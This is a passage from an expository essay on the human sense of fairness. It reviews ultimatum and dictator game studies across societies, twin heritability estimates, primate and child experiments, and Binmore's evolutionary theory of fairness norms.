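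Pairs may also have kept more because they decided together. In *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, Bornstein and Yaniv compared individuals with teams of three in two experiments, each with 80 male students in Jerusalem. Every team discussed its decision face to face and split its winnings equally, and teams bargained over three times as much money so that the stakes per person were the same. In the first experiment, individual proposers asked for 51.4 per cent of the money on average and teams asked for 60.8. In the second, which gave players more privacy, the figures were 56.4 and 66.6. Across both experiments, responders refused only one of the 20 offers from teams and one of the 20 from individuals. Teams accepted three offers that left them only 20 per cent. Bornstein and Yaniv think that discussion helped teams to see the strength of the proposer's position, which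 would explain why they both demanded more and accepted less. They also mention that the norm for bargaining between groups may be less generous than the norm between individuals. In that case, two teams could both consider it fair for one to ask for 65 per cent, although the same people would object to that demand if they were bargaining alone.

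## How much do fair offers differ between societies?

If people bring their society's standard of fairness into an experiment, players from different societies should divide money differently the first time they play. Early experiments gave little sign of this. In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the ultimatum game with students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo, using 27 to 30 pairs in each city. In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) describe little variation among these four groups and students who later played in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Students most often offer half the money, and their average offer is usually between 40 and 45 per cent.

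Similar offers can come from different motives. In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner fitted Roth's data with a model in which each player may want the other to earn more or less. On average, responders in all four countries wanted proposers to earn less, but proposers wanted responders to earn less in only some of the countries. The players were university students, a narrow sample of humanity even across continents.

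### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 per cent on average and most often 15 per cent, and responders accepted 20 of the 21 offers. When Henrich used the same procedure with graduate students in Los Angeles, they offered 48 per cent.

Twelve researchers then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players didn't know who their partners were, played once, and divided at least a day's wages. The table shows eight of the societies.

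| Society | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers that responders refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 50% | – |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | 43% | 50% | 2 of 15 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
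| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |

There is no figure for refusals in Lamalera because the researcher there showed responders made-up offers. He also used packs of cigarettes instead of cash, so that the game wouldn't look like gambling.

Low offers did not always provoke refusals. Almost half of the offers to Tsimane responders were 30 per cent or less, and the responders accepted every one. Hadza responders refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less.

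Henrich and colleagues used the refusals to estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most in each society. Proposers generally offered more than that, although among the Hadza and one group of Sangu farmers in Tanzania the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A strong dislike of risk is unlikely to explain the higher offers. It would account for those of the Shona in Zimbabwe only if players valued a 50% chance of $9 no more than a guaranteed four cents.

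Proposers may still have been cautious, because they didn't know what others would refuse. In six societies, the average offer was high enough to make sense even under the most pessimistic guess about refusals that the data allowed. Researchers also ran the dictator game, in which recipients can't refuse, in three societies. The average gifts were 20 per cent of the money among the Hadza, 31 per cent among the Orma of Kenya and 32 per cent among the Tsimane. These gifts were 60 to 86 per cent as large as offers in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal probably explains only a minor part of what proposers gave.

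The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. In their villages, as in much of Melanesia, someone who accepts a large gift takes on a debt, and the giver may later demand repayment at an awkward time or in the form of political support, so people often turn down big gifts they didn't ask for. Nobody could collect such a debt in an anonymous game, so the players seem to have applied a habit from daily life. A player who refuses $6 out of $10 for this reason may not think the division is unfair.

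### From the whale hunt to the game

Henrich and colleagues found similar links between everyday sharing and behaviour in the game elsewhere. When a whaling crew in Lamalera brings in a large catch, one person cuts it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others in the village. In the game, 63 per cent of Lamalera proposers offered half, and most of the rest offered more. Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and give up their own share. The Hadza also share meat, but with complaints, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak it into their shelters. In the game, Hadza proposers made low offers, which responders often refused.

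These explanations are plausible, but the researchers matched them to the results afterwards. Both the Aché and the Hadza share meat widely, so if the Hadza had been generous in the game, the same custom could have explained that. To help the Aché understand the game, the researcher working with them had also compared it to how they divide the fat of hunted animals, which may have prompted them to treat the money like meat.

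The Orma provide a better test. They played a public goods game, in which each player can put money into a common fund that the experimenter doubles and shares equally among the players. They recognised it as a *harambee*, a collection for something like a school or a road, to which richer households are supposed to give more. Richer players did give more, but wealth made no difference to offers in the ultimatum game, which the Orma had not connected with the harambee. Only 24 people played the public goods game, but the result suggests that the players were following a rule for a familiar situation. If the games had measured how generous each person was, wealth should have mattered in both or in neither.

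### Markets and cooperation

To explain the differences between societies, the researchers ranked them by how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with others outside their immediate family. They did this by standing in a line and changing places until everyone agreed with the order. They also ranked the societies by how much people traded in markets, how large their settlements were and how politically complex they were, and averaged these three rankings into a market score. In the fitted equation,

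average offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation + 1.2 × market,

with offers in per cent. The Machiguenga had a cooperation score of 1 and a market score of 4.5, so the equation predicts an average offer of 34 per cent. They actually offered 26. For Lamalera, with scores of 7 and 9, it predicts 52 per cent, and the actual figure was 57. Together, the two scores account for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies.

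The rankings were partly a matter of judgement. Henrich knew the results when he ranked the societies by political complexity, but an outside expert who didn't know the results produced nearly the same order. The small sample is a bigger problem, because with only 15 or so societies, a couple of unusual ones can change the result considerably.

The link between markets and higher offers mostly disappears within societies. In six of them, people who worked for wages made about the same offers as people who didn't. Wage workers clearly offered more only among the Orma. Among the Tsimane, a village's distance from the area's only market town didn't predict offers either. If trading with strangers directly taught people to make fair offers, those who traded most should have made the highest ones. Henrich and colleagues think people learn standards of fairness from their community, in which case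 someone who never goes to market could pick them up from neighbours who do. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether markets encourage fair dealing or fair dealing helps markets to grow.

Offers also varied widely within each society. The proposer's society accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers.

### The second round

A second round of experiments used a more standard procedure and mostly new populations. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) report how 1,762 adults from 15 populations responded to unequal offers. In the ultimatum game, each responder decided in advance whether to accept or refuse each possible offer, so the researchers could learn which offers people would refuse even if nobody made a low one.

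In every population, more people refused as offers fell from half the money to nothing, but refusal rates varied widely. Overall, 56.5 per cent of people would refuse an offer of 10 per cent of the money. In five populations, including the Tsimane and the people of Yasawa in Fiji, fewer than 15 per cent would refuse it, while in four others more than 60 per cent would. Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most Yasawans accepted even an offer of nothing, which they could have refused at no cost.

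The participants also played a game in which a third person could punish the proposer. Suppose Ann has $100 and gives Bob $10 of it. Carol, who has $50, can pay $10 to make Ann lose $30. Overall, two thirds of the people in Carol's position would pay to punish someone who gave nothing. About 28 per cent of the Tsimane and Hadza would, compared with over 90 per cent of the Gusii and Maragoli in Kenya. Populations that punished more also tended to give more in the dictator game.

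People outside New Guinea also refused generous offers. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations, people became more likely to refuse as offers rose above half, and in two of these, around half or more would refuse the entire sum. Societies clearly differ in what they consider too much, though refusing offers that are too low may be close to universal.

Henrich (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used the second round to test the connection with markets again. This time the researchers measured the share of each household's calories that came from the market. The average ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and Missouri. People in communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food offered about 2 to 3.4 points more, depending on the game. This held after the researchers accounted for age, education, income and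 several other factors.

In the dictator game, average offers ranged from 26 to 47 per cent, and market integration accounted for about half of the variation between populations. The Au were again an exception, making fairly high offers although they bought only 1 per cent of their food. The share of food bought is a much better measure of market integration than the earlier rankings, and finding the same connection in ten new populations makes it considerably more believable. The results still don't show whether markets or fair offers came first.

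The evidence on religion is weaker. Christians and Muslims offered about 6 points more than other people in the dictator game and 10 points more in the ultimatum game, but hardly any more in the game with a third person. Since 89 per cent of the participants were Christian or Muslim, the comparison depends on a few people in a few places. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for people's continent, and Henrich calls any conclusion about religion tentative.

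Willingness to punish was more closely related to community size. The fitted model predicts that the most common response is to accept any offer in a community of 50 people, and to refuse anything under half in a community of 5,000. Henrich's explanation is that gossip and reputation keep people behaving fairly in a small village but work less well in a large one, where more people have to be willing to punish.

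In his view, standards of fairness towards strangers developed along with markets and large communities, and these games measure those standards because they involve cash and anonymous partners. If he is right, low offers do not mean that people lack a sense of fairness. A Hadza man who gives an unknown partner 20 per cent may have much stricter ideas about how to share a giraffe with his camp.

### Did everyone play the same game?

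Offers could differ between societies because some players misunderstood the rules. The researchers tested people before they played and, in the first round, generally excluded those who had trouble. Among the Mapuche in Chile, players' understanding of the game did not predict their choices. Among Hadza women, those who understood it better offered more, but so did those in larger camps, so the cause is unclear. In the second round, participants had to answer at least two test questions in a row correctly. These checks make confusion an unlikely explanation for most of the differences. They are less useful for establishing whether players believed their choices would stay secret.

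In the first round, procedures also varied from place to place, and each researcher usually worked with people he or she already knew, which could have affected the offers. The best evidence against this explanation comes from the village of Conambo in Ecuador, where Achuar and Quichua people live together and often marry one another. The same researcher used the same procedure with both groups and paired people at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders. Achuar proposers offered 43 per cent and Quichua proposers 25 per cent. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 14 or 15 proposers, but neither the experimenter nor the risk of refusal can easily explain it.

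In a commentary published with the work of Henrich and colleagues, Binmore accepts the results but not the conclusion that they discredit economic theory. He expects people to start with whatever social norm the game brings to mind and to adapt as they gain experience, which people who play only once can't do. On this view, the results from the 15 societies show how widely starting points differ, but not where the Machiguenga or the Aché would end up after forty rounds. The robots at Michigan similarly gave different groups different starting points.

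The Psychologist reports that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had a different concern about the punishment experiments. He pointed out that people in ancestral societies lived in small groups where everyone knew one another, so they would rarely if ever have punished anyone anonymously, and natural selection could not have adapted them to doing so. His concern is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about human evolution from the games, but it doesn't cast doubt on the differences between societies.

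### Twenty-one villages of one people

People who share a culture can differ as much as people who don't, which is the most serious challenge to a cultural explanation. Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness* describes a 2013 study by the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace, who invited 340 people from 21 villages in central India to play the ultimatum game. All of them were Pahari Korwa, who speak one language and still depend on hunting and gathering. Forests or hills separate neighbouring villages.

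The most common offer overall was half the money. But The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014) reports that some villages offered around 30 per cent and others as much as 70. That range is wider than the gap between Lamalera and the Quichua. Responders accepted all but five offers, so fear of refusal is a poor explanation for the differences. Lamba and Mace argue that fairness may not be a cultural norm, or at least not one that a whole ethnic and linguistic group shares. They suggest that individuals, rather than norms passed down within a culture, may account for the variation that other researchers attribute to culture.

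Some of the range is probably due to chance, because each village had only about eight proposers if everyone invited took part. If the villages didn't really differ, and individual offers typically fell about 15 percentage points from the average, the averages for 21 groups of eight would still spread over roughly 20 points. That is half the range that The Dish reports, so real differences between the villages are still likely.

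Supporters of the cultural explanation can reply that a village may have its own norm. Henrich and colleagues had already found such local variation in 2005. Among the Tsimane, the proposer's village was the best predictor of an offer. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 per cent on average, compared with 27 per cent in the smaller camps, although people move freely between camps. In his 2010 analysis, Henrich accordingly treats norms as belonging to communities rather than to whole peoples.

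This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory harder to test. If ethnic groups, villages and temporary camps can all have their own norms, almost any difference could count as cultural. The Michigan experiment suggests a way to check whether a difference is cultural. If villagers follow a local norm, people in the same village should be able to predict one another's offers and largely agree about what is fair, while people two villages away should not. Differences that come from individual circumstances, such as how much food a household has, should appear even among villagers who agree about what is fair.

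### What spectators in different countries call fair

Offers alone can't show that societies disagree about what is fair, so surveys of spectators are better evidence. In the *Fairness Across the World* survey, people cared more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of reducing it, but countries differed over whether luck is an acceptable source.

People in heavily commercial societies tend to give strangers a larger share of the money, but we can't infer from that whether they think a lucky stranger should keep the money.

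National figures, like those for an ethnic group, can also hide large differences. Many countries in the survey had substantial numbers of both libertarians and egalitarians, so two people in the same country may differ more in their views of fairness than the averages for two distant countries do.

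## What is the evidence that a sense of fairness is inherited?

People in the same country often disagree about fairness, and some of that disagreement may be genetic. Researchers have looked for evidence of inheritance by comparing twins, testing other primates and watching young children. People could inherit a fixed idea of the right split, a capacity for fairness that each society shapes differently, or only a general ability to learn, and these methods don't all test the same possibility.

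### Twins in the ultimatum game

Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007), in *Heritability of Ultimatum Game Responder Behavior*, had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game for real money. The study included 329 pairs, and each twin played both roles, according to National Geographic's *Genes affect our likelihood to punish unfair play*. Wallace and colleagues estimated that genetic differences explained more than 40 per cent of the variation in responders' refusals. They found no genetic influence on proposers' offers, as Reuter, Felten and colleagues (2013) note in *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making*.

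Such estimates come from comparing two kinds of twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let a² be the part of the variation that comes from genes and c² the part that comes from the twins' shared upbringing. In the standard model, the correlation between identical twins is a² + c² and the correlation between fraternal twins is a²/2 + c², so

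a² = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation).

If refusals correlated at 0.4 between identical twins and 0.2 between fraternal twins, heritability would be 40 per cent. Shared upbringing would explain none of the variation, and the other 60 per cent would come from individual experience and measurement error.

Heritability estimates can be very uncertain. Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, studied 93 pairs of twins in Beijing. Each twin responded to 48 offers of between 4 and 50 per cent of the money, half of them supposedly from people and half from a computer. The estimated heritability of accepting offers from people was 37 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 14 to 56, assuming that shared upbringing has no effect. When the researchers allowed for such an effect, the interval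 ran from zero to 56, so the twins' answers alone can't rule out that genes play no part.

The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* lists several other influences that the standard twin model leaves out, including interactions between genes and upbringing, as well as environments that identical twins share more than fraternal twins do. If parents treat identical twins more alike, the model counts the resulting similarity as genetic.

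Jin and colleagues also used each responder's refusals to estimate what share the responder considered acceptable at the start and how quickly the responder revised that standard as new offers came in. Heritability was 41 per cent for the starting standard and 36 per cent for the speed of revision, again with wide intervals. Genes that affect the speed of revision needn't make people prefer any particular division. Two fast learners who joined different groups at Michigan could have ended up with very different ideas of a fair claim, partly because of genes that made them quick to revise.

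The researchers linked this speed to variants of a gene for a dopamine receptor, but the links fell just short of statistical significance. Findings about single genes in samples this small often fail to replicate.

### What heritability does not measure

Heritability describes differences within one population. Natural Rationality's *The Ultimatum Game* (2007) quotes Wallace and colleagues' own warning that heritability "measures the genetically determined variation around some average behavior" and so gives no direct evidence of how that behaviour evolved.

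A trait can be innate yet have almost no heritability. Nearly everybody is born with two hands, and most people with only one lost the other in an accident, so genes explain little of the variation in the number of hands. A highly heritable trait can also be easy to change. Tall parents tend to have tall children, yet average height rose considerably in many countries as people ate better.

Even if the Swedish estimate is right that genes explain 40 per cent of the variation among Swedes, they may explain none of the difference between Swedes and the Machiguenga. In the first round of experiments in small-scale societies, Tsimane responders accepted every offer, so a twin study of their decisions would have found no variation to explain. This would not have shown that genes have less to do with fairness among the Tsimane than among Swedes.

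Heritability can also change with the situation. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015) asked twins how much they would give to a common fund. The heritability estimates were fairly small, but larger when the twins knew that others had given a lot.

### Cucumber and grapes

If chimpanzees or monkeys object to unequal shares, the objection probably doesn't depend on human culture. Finding no objection in them would be only weak evidence that people don't inherit one, because humans could have evolved it after their ancestors separated from those of other apes.

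Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal began this line of research in 2003 with capuchin monkeys. A monkey traded a token to an experimenter for a piece of cucumber. Capuchins much prefer grapes, and when a neighbour got one for the same trade, the monkey more often kept the token or rejected the cucumber, and sometimes threw it at the experimenter.

The psychologist Clive Wynne objected that the partner might not matter. Fletcher (2008) explains that the monkeys refused on 43 per cent of trials when a partner got a grape, but were just as likely to refuse when they saw a grape and no partner was there. But Brosnan and de Waal had noticed that refusals rose during the sessions with a partner and fell during those without one. This suggests that the partner mattered, though five monkeys are too few to establish it.

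It is also unclear why an animal that dislikes inequality would refuse the worse reward. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses $2 also deprives the proposer of $8, so both end up with nothing. But when a capuchin throws away its cucumber, its neighbour still has a grape. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a 2018 review, points out that refusals in animal experiments generally increase inequality. The monkey may be protesting to the experimenter, but this doesn't make the shares more equal.

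Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, reanalysed the original data from 23 studies of 302 animals from 18 species to test whether animals refused more often when a partner got a better deal, or whenever better food was visible. The table gives their estimates as odds ratios, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference, while a ratio of 1.67 would raise an animal's normal refusal rate from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent.

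| Comparison | All species | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gets a better deal, compared with all other conditions | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 0.93 (0.53–1.67) | 1.45 (0.75–2.66) |
| Better food is on show, compared with no better food | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 1.73 (0.96–3.40) | 2.66 (0.74–10.2) |
| Partner gets a better deal, compared with better food merely on show | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) | 0.92 (0.51–1.89) | 1.39 (0.86–2.29) |

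The last row matters most because it separates envy of a partner from disappointment about food. Across all species, the partner made no difference. However, the interval for capuchins is wide enough that a partner's better deal could double their odds of refusing. Ritov and colleagues left out all the dog studies, which have often reported a reaction to inequality, because they generally measured that reaction differently.

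Disappointment affects people too. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (2013) describes an experiment in which adults refused more unequal offers from people than from a computer, but they also refused many of the computer's. Nobody else would have gained from the computer's offers, so some human refusals are not objections to another person getting more.

Researchers still dispute whether other species respond badly when a partner does better. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, maintains that some do. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, found that six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo refused more often when they were worse off than their partners.

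The bonobo researchers also repeated an earlier test in which either a human or a machine handed out the food. Chimpanzees in that test had refused food more often when a human was in charge, whether or not a partner was present, as if they were disappointed in the human. Disappointment did not explain the bonobos' behaviour, and an aversion to inequality explained it only partly. Refusals were rare in the token experiment, at 57 in 1,138 trials.

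Small differences in method may explain some of the conflicting results. According to *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a 2025 paper on capuchins, results on inequality seem to vary with apparently minor details of the experiment or the animals' housing. A reaction that depends on such details would be a weak basis for a theory about the origins of human fairness.

### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

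In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) had 11 chimpanzees bargain over raisins. The proposer chose between two trays, each with one dish for the proposer and one for the responder, and pulled one tray halfway towards the cages. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it for a minute, in which case neither got anything. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The table shows the results for each alternative tray.

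| Alternative (proposer–responder) | Proposers who chose 8–2 | Responders who refused 8–2 | Responders who refused the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 2–8 | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 100% | 11% | – |
| 10–0 | 54% | 14% | 44% |

People given the same choices refuse an 8–2 split most often when the proposer could have offered 5–5, and least often when the only alternative was 10–0. The chimpanzees showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. They rarely seemed upset, and had displays or tantrums in under 2 per cent of trials. The same animals had reacted that way 40 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment that took food away from them.

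The weak point is the last row, where responders accepted 56 per cent of offers of no raisins. A chimpanzee that cared only about raisins would gain nothing by accepting these offers. Jensen and colleagues think the animals sometimes couldn't resist pulling. If so, their failure to refuse two raisins is weaker evidence that they found that offer acceptable.

In *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013) used tokens instead of trays. One token gave each animal three pieces of food, and the other gave the proposer five and the responder one. The proposer chose a token and passed it to the responder, who could hand it to the experimenter or keep it. If the responder kept it, neither got any food. All four chimpanzee proposers chose the equal token more often in this game than when the partner had no say. Children aged three to five, who played for stickers,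 changed their choices in a similar way.

But no responder of either species ever refused, and the experimenters had not taught them that they could. Henrich and Silk (2013), in *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game*, argue that the chimpanzees may have been confused about giving a token to a partner, and so chose more randomly. In two of the three distinct pairs, the proposer's choices were indistinguishable from an even mix of the two tokens. This objection is strong because an animal that usually takes the selfish token will look fairer if it starts choosing at random.

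Later experiments suggest that apes respond to bargaining power. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) gave responders an alternative to the proposer's offer, much like the $4 Ann could get elsewhere. Proposers then tended to make fairer offers, and responders used their alternative to reject unequal ones. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) report that chimpanzees also raised their offers over time when two proposers competed for one responder. Animals can therefore reach more equal divisions by pursuing their own advantage, so more generous offers alone are poor evidence of a shared standard.

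### What infants expect

Infants can't refuse a share or explain what is fair, so researchers measure how long they look at a scene. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* describes a typical experiment, in which a cartoon animal hands out strawberries to two others. If infants look longer at an unequal division, researchers infer that they expected an equal one.

According to *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* (2025), some experiments have found this reaction at four months and several others between nine and 15 months. Nineteen-month-olds, however, are surprised by an equal division when one recipient has worked harder than the other.

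Four-month-olds have had little opportunity to learn rules of sharing, so these results are fairly good evidence of an early tendency to expect equal shares. By 19 months, children have watched their families share many meals and may have learned to expect it. The results are weaker evidence of a moral standard, since a baby may look longer at an uneven division because it is unusual, without disapproving of it. Other experiments, however, suggest that infants also judge the individuals who divide things.

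### Refusing less and refusing more

Older children can show what they will give up to avoid an unequal division. In *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged four to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair decided whether to accept a division of sweets or refuse it and leave both with nothing. In some trials the decider would get one sweet and the other child four, and in others it was the reverse.

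By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were refusing shares smaller than the other child's more often than they refused equal shares. Children refused larger shares in only three societies, Canada, Uganda and the United States, and they began to do so later. Refusing a smaller share therefore looks much more like a common human trait than refusing a larger one.

A child who refuses one sweet when another child would get four may be acting out of spite rather than a belief in equality, because the decider loses one sweet and the other child loses four. *Inequity aversion in dogs* cites evidence by McAuliffe, Blake and Felix Warneken that spite drives these refusals. Spite can't explain why a child refuses four sweets when the other would get one, because the decider then loses more than the other child. This second kind of refusal, which is harder to explain by self-interest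 or spite, is the one that varies between societies.

Children who refuse an unfair division may not consider it morally wrong. They might refuse it whether they see it as a moral wrong, like hitting someone, or as a breach of convention, like wearing pyjamas to school. *No Fair!*, a 2026 study, examines which of these views children hold.

### Members and outsiders

Children also expect people to favour their own group, though they may have learned to. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* cites an experiment in which 17-month-olds expected someone dividing scarce resources to favour members of her own group. The toddlers' expectation doesn't mean they approved of the favouritism.

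Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken (2014), in *Development of In-Group Favoritism in Children's Third-Party Punishment of Selfishness*, assigned children aged six and eight to new groups in the laboratory. The children learned how one child had divided sweets with another and could give up some of their own sweets to punish a selfish division. Six-year-olds punished more when the selfish child was from outside their group, and also when the victim belonged to their own group.

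Eight-year-olds punished more overall. They were still harsher on selfish outsiders, but they were equally willing to punish on behalf of members and outsiders, so part of the bias had disappeared. They may have learned that a rule should protect everyone, or become better at applying a rule they already had. However, the adults in Papua New Guinea protected victims from their own clan much more than other victims, so children do not grow into impartial punishers everywhere.

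Personal relationships also affect how children share. In *Factors of children's allocation behavior* (2024), children divided things equally in 20.7 per cent of cases overall, but in 57.3 per cent when sharing with a child they disliked. They may have seen an equal split as the least they owed someone they did not want to help.

### What looks shared and what looks learned

Objecting to getting less than someone else is the part of a sense of fairness that all humans are most likely to share. An early expectation of equal division may also be universal, but the evidence for it comes mostly from looking times. Willingness to give up an advantage seems to depend more on learning, because it appeared in only some of the seven societies. The range of people to whom children apply a fairness rule also seems to depend more on learning; it widened between the ages of six and eight in the experiment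 with new groups.

A component of the sense of fairness can be universal without being innate. Children everywhere have to share food and attention, and this could teach them all to object when they get less. Twin studies can't show whether a universal component is innate, because they only measure differences between people.

Even if the objection to getting the smaller share is innate, adults don't always act on it. The Tsimane responders may have disliked getting less, but they didn't treat that as a reason to refuse.

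## Can a sense of fairness be evolved and still vary from group to group?

A trait that all humans inherit can still lead to different behaviour in different places. Almost any child can learn a language, but which one depends on the people around them. Ken Binmore, whose team ran the Michigan experiment, believes that fairness works in a similar way. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he proposes that natural selection gave everyone the same procedure for judging what is fair, and culture supplies the numbers that go into it.

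### Why foragers needed a way to choose

The theory starts from the fact that people who deal with one another repeatedly can keep up many different arrangements. Suppose two neighbours can each cooperate or cheat. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But if they meet every day, and each will stop cooperating for good once cheated, a cheater gains 1 today and loses 1 on every later day, so anyone patient enough will cooperate.

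Game theorists proved a general version of this result, called the folk theorem, in the 1950s. Almost any arrangement can last if each person gets at least as much as they could secure while the others were punishing them. People must also be patient, expect to keep meeting, and be able to see what others do. A band of foragers could therefore have sustained many ways of sharing meat. A chief could have picked one, but Binmore thinks our foraging ancestors had no chiefs and that a sense of fairness evolved as their way of choosing.

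He has small problems in mind, such as who goes through a door first or who gets a parking space. He thinks people's sense of fairness is adapted to these problems, which they usually solve without noticing. He compares using it elsewhere to the behavior of a young jackdaw that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz saw going through the motions of a bath on a marble table. The movements revealed the bird's instinct but did it no good there. By the same reasoning, a bargaining experiment can show what rules people bring to it even if those rules don't suit the game.

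### From sharing meat to imagining another life

Binmore suggests that the procedure grew out of sharing food. A vampire bat is likely to die if it goes about sixty hours without blood. Bats give blood to hungry roostmates, especially those that have helped them before, and this sharing works as a kind of mutual insurance.

Suppose Ann and Bob are foragers. Each day one of them, with equal probability, brings home 10 kilograms of meat and the other finds nothing. If the lucky one keeps 8 kilograms and gives away 2, each has an even chance of getting 8 or 2. If they share equally, each always gets 5. The average is 5 in both cases, but a meal matters more to someone who is starving than to someone who is nearly full, so before they know who will be lucky, both should prefer to share equally.

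This resembles John Rawls's thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. But the original position would require Ann to imagine being Bob, which could never happen, whereas she really could turn out to be unlucky. Binmore thinks family life made this further step possible. Natural selection should lead animals to care about relatives in proportion to the genes they share, so that a person counts a full cousin's welfare as worth about an eighth of their own. People were therefore already used to weighing someone else's welfare against their own, and could extend the habit to strangers by treating them as honorary relatives. Binmore presents parts of this history as guesswork.

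The deal people would make in the original position depends on whether anyone can enforce it. Binmore accepts John Harsanyi's conclusion that, if an outside power could enforce the deal, people would choose the greatest total welfare, after adjusting for how they compare one person's welfare with another's. Without such a power, anyone who disliked the position they ended up in could demand that the exercise be run again. Binmore argues that only deals in which gains are proportional to people's weights would survive this.

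### How weights change the fair split

Suppose Ann and Bob can share $12 if they agree, and that otherwise Ann gets $2 and Bob nothing. They have $10 to gain.

| Weight of Ann to Bob | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Ann ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $5 | $5 | $7 | $5 |
| 2 to 3 | $4 | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| 1 to 4 | $2 | $8 | $4 | $8 |

The procedure is the same in every row. Binmore compares it to the deep structure that all languages may share, and the weights to the language a person speaks. He thinks people pick up the weights by unconsciously copying those they admire.

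Binmore also expects the weights to change over time until the proportional division matches the Nash solution. In the Michigan game, the Nash division was 8.4 tickets for player I and 2.9 for player II, so player I should eventually count about 2.9 times as much as player II. The fair answers in the two groups described at the start imply ratios of about 1.7 and 3.8. Both groups had stopped moving by the end and showed no sign of approaching the same ratio, although forty games may be too few for the change he expects.

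A more serious problem is that some pair of weights will fit any division in which both people gain. The theory can therefore describe all 21 Michigan groups once their results are known. To do more than describe them, it has to include a claim about fairness that doesn't depend on choosing the weights afterwards.

### Do all fairness norms respond alike?

Binmore predicts that in every well-established society, the fairness norms people actually use should respond in the same direction to need, ability, effort and social status, though the size of the response may differ. The lecture gives the direction only for status, where a person of high status should get a smaller share.

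Binmore's earlier essay on the evolution of fairness norms gives an example of how need and ability could matter. Adam, who has the greater need, is sharing a kill with Eve, who is the better hunter. The table gives Adam's share once the weights have fully adjusted.

| Relationship | If the whole band enforces sharing | If the two must enforce it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 50% | 17% |
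| Cousins | 55% | 17% |
| Brother and sister | 67% | 33% |

When the band enforces sharing, it takes the meat away from anyone who squabbles over it, so Eve's skill gives her no advantage. When nobody else will step in, her skill leaves her better off if they fail to agree, so she gets more. Adam's greater need helps him when Eve is a close relative, because she cares about his welfare, but not when she is a stranger. A fair test of the prediction would therefore need to compare societies in which the same sort of people enforce the norm in the same sort of relationship.

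The evidence on need is mixed. Spectators in Jerusalem gave Smith extra fruit because his body absorbed less of the vitamin, though he and Jones were not described as relatives. This suggests that need matters, but doesn't fit the example, in which need makes no difference between strangers. Hardly anyone chose the Nash division either. Binmore could reply that the respondents were using weights they had learned in families or hospitals. If so, it's hard to know in advance when those weights should have come to produce the Nash division.

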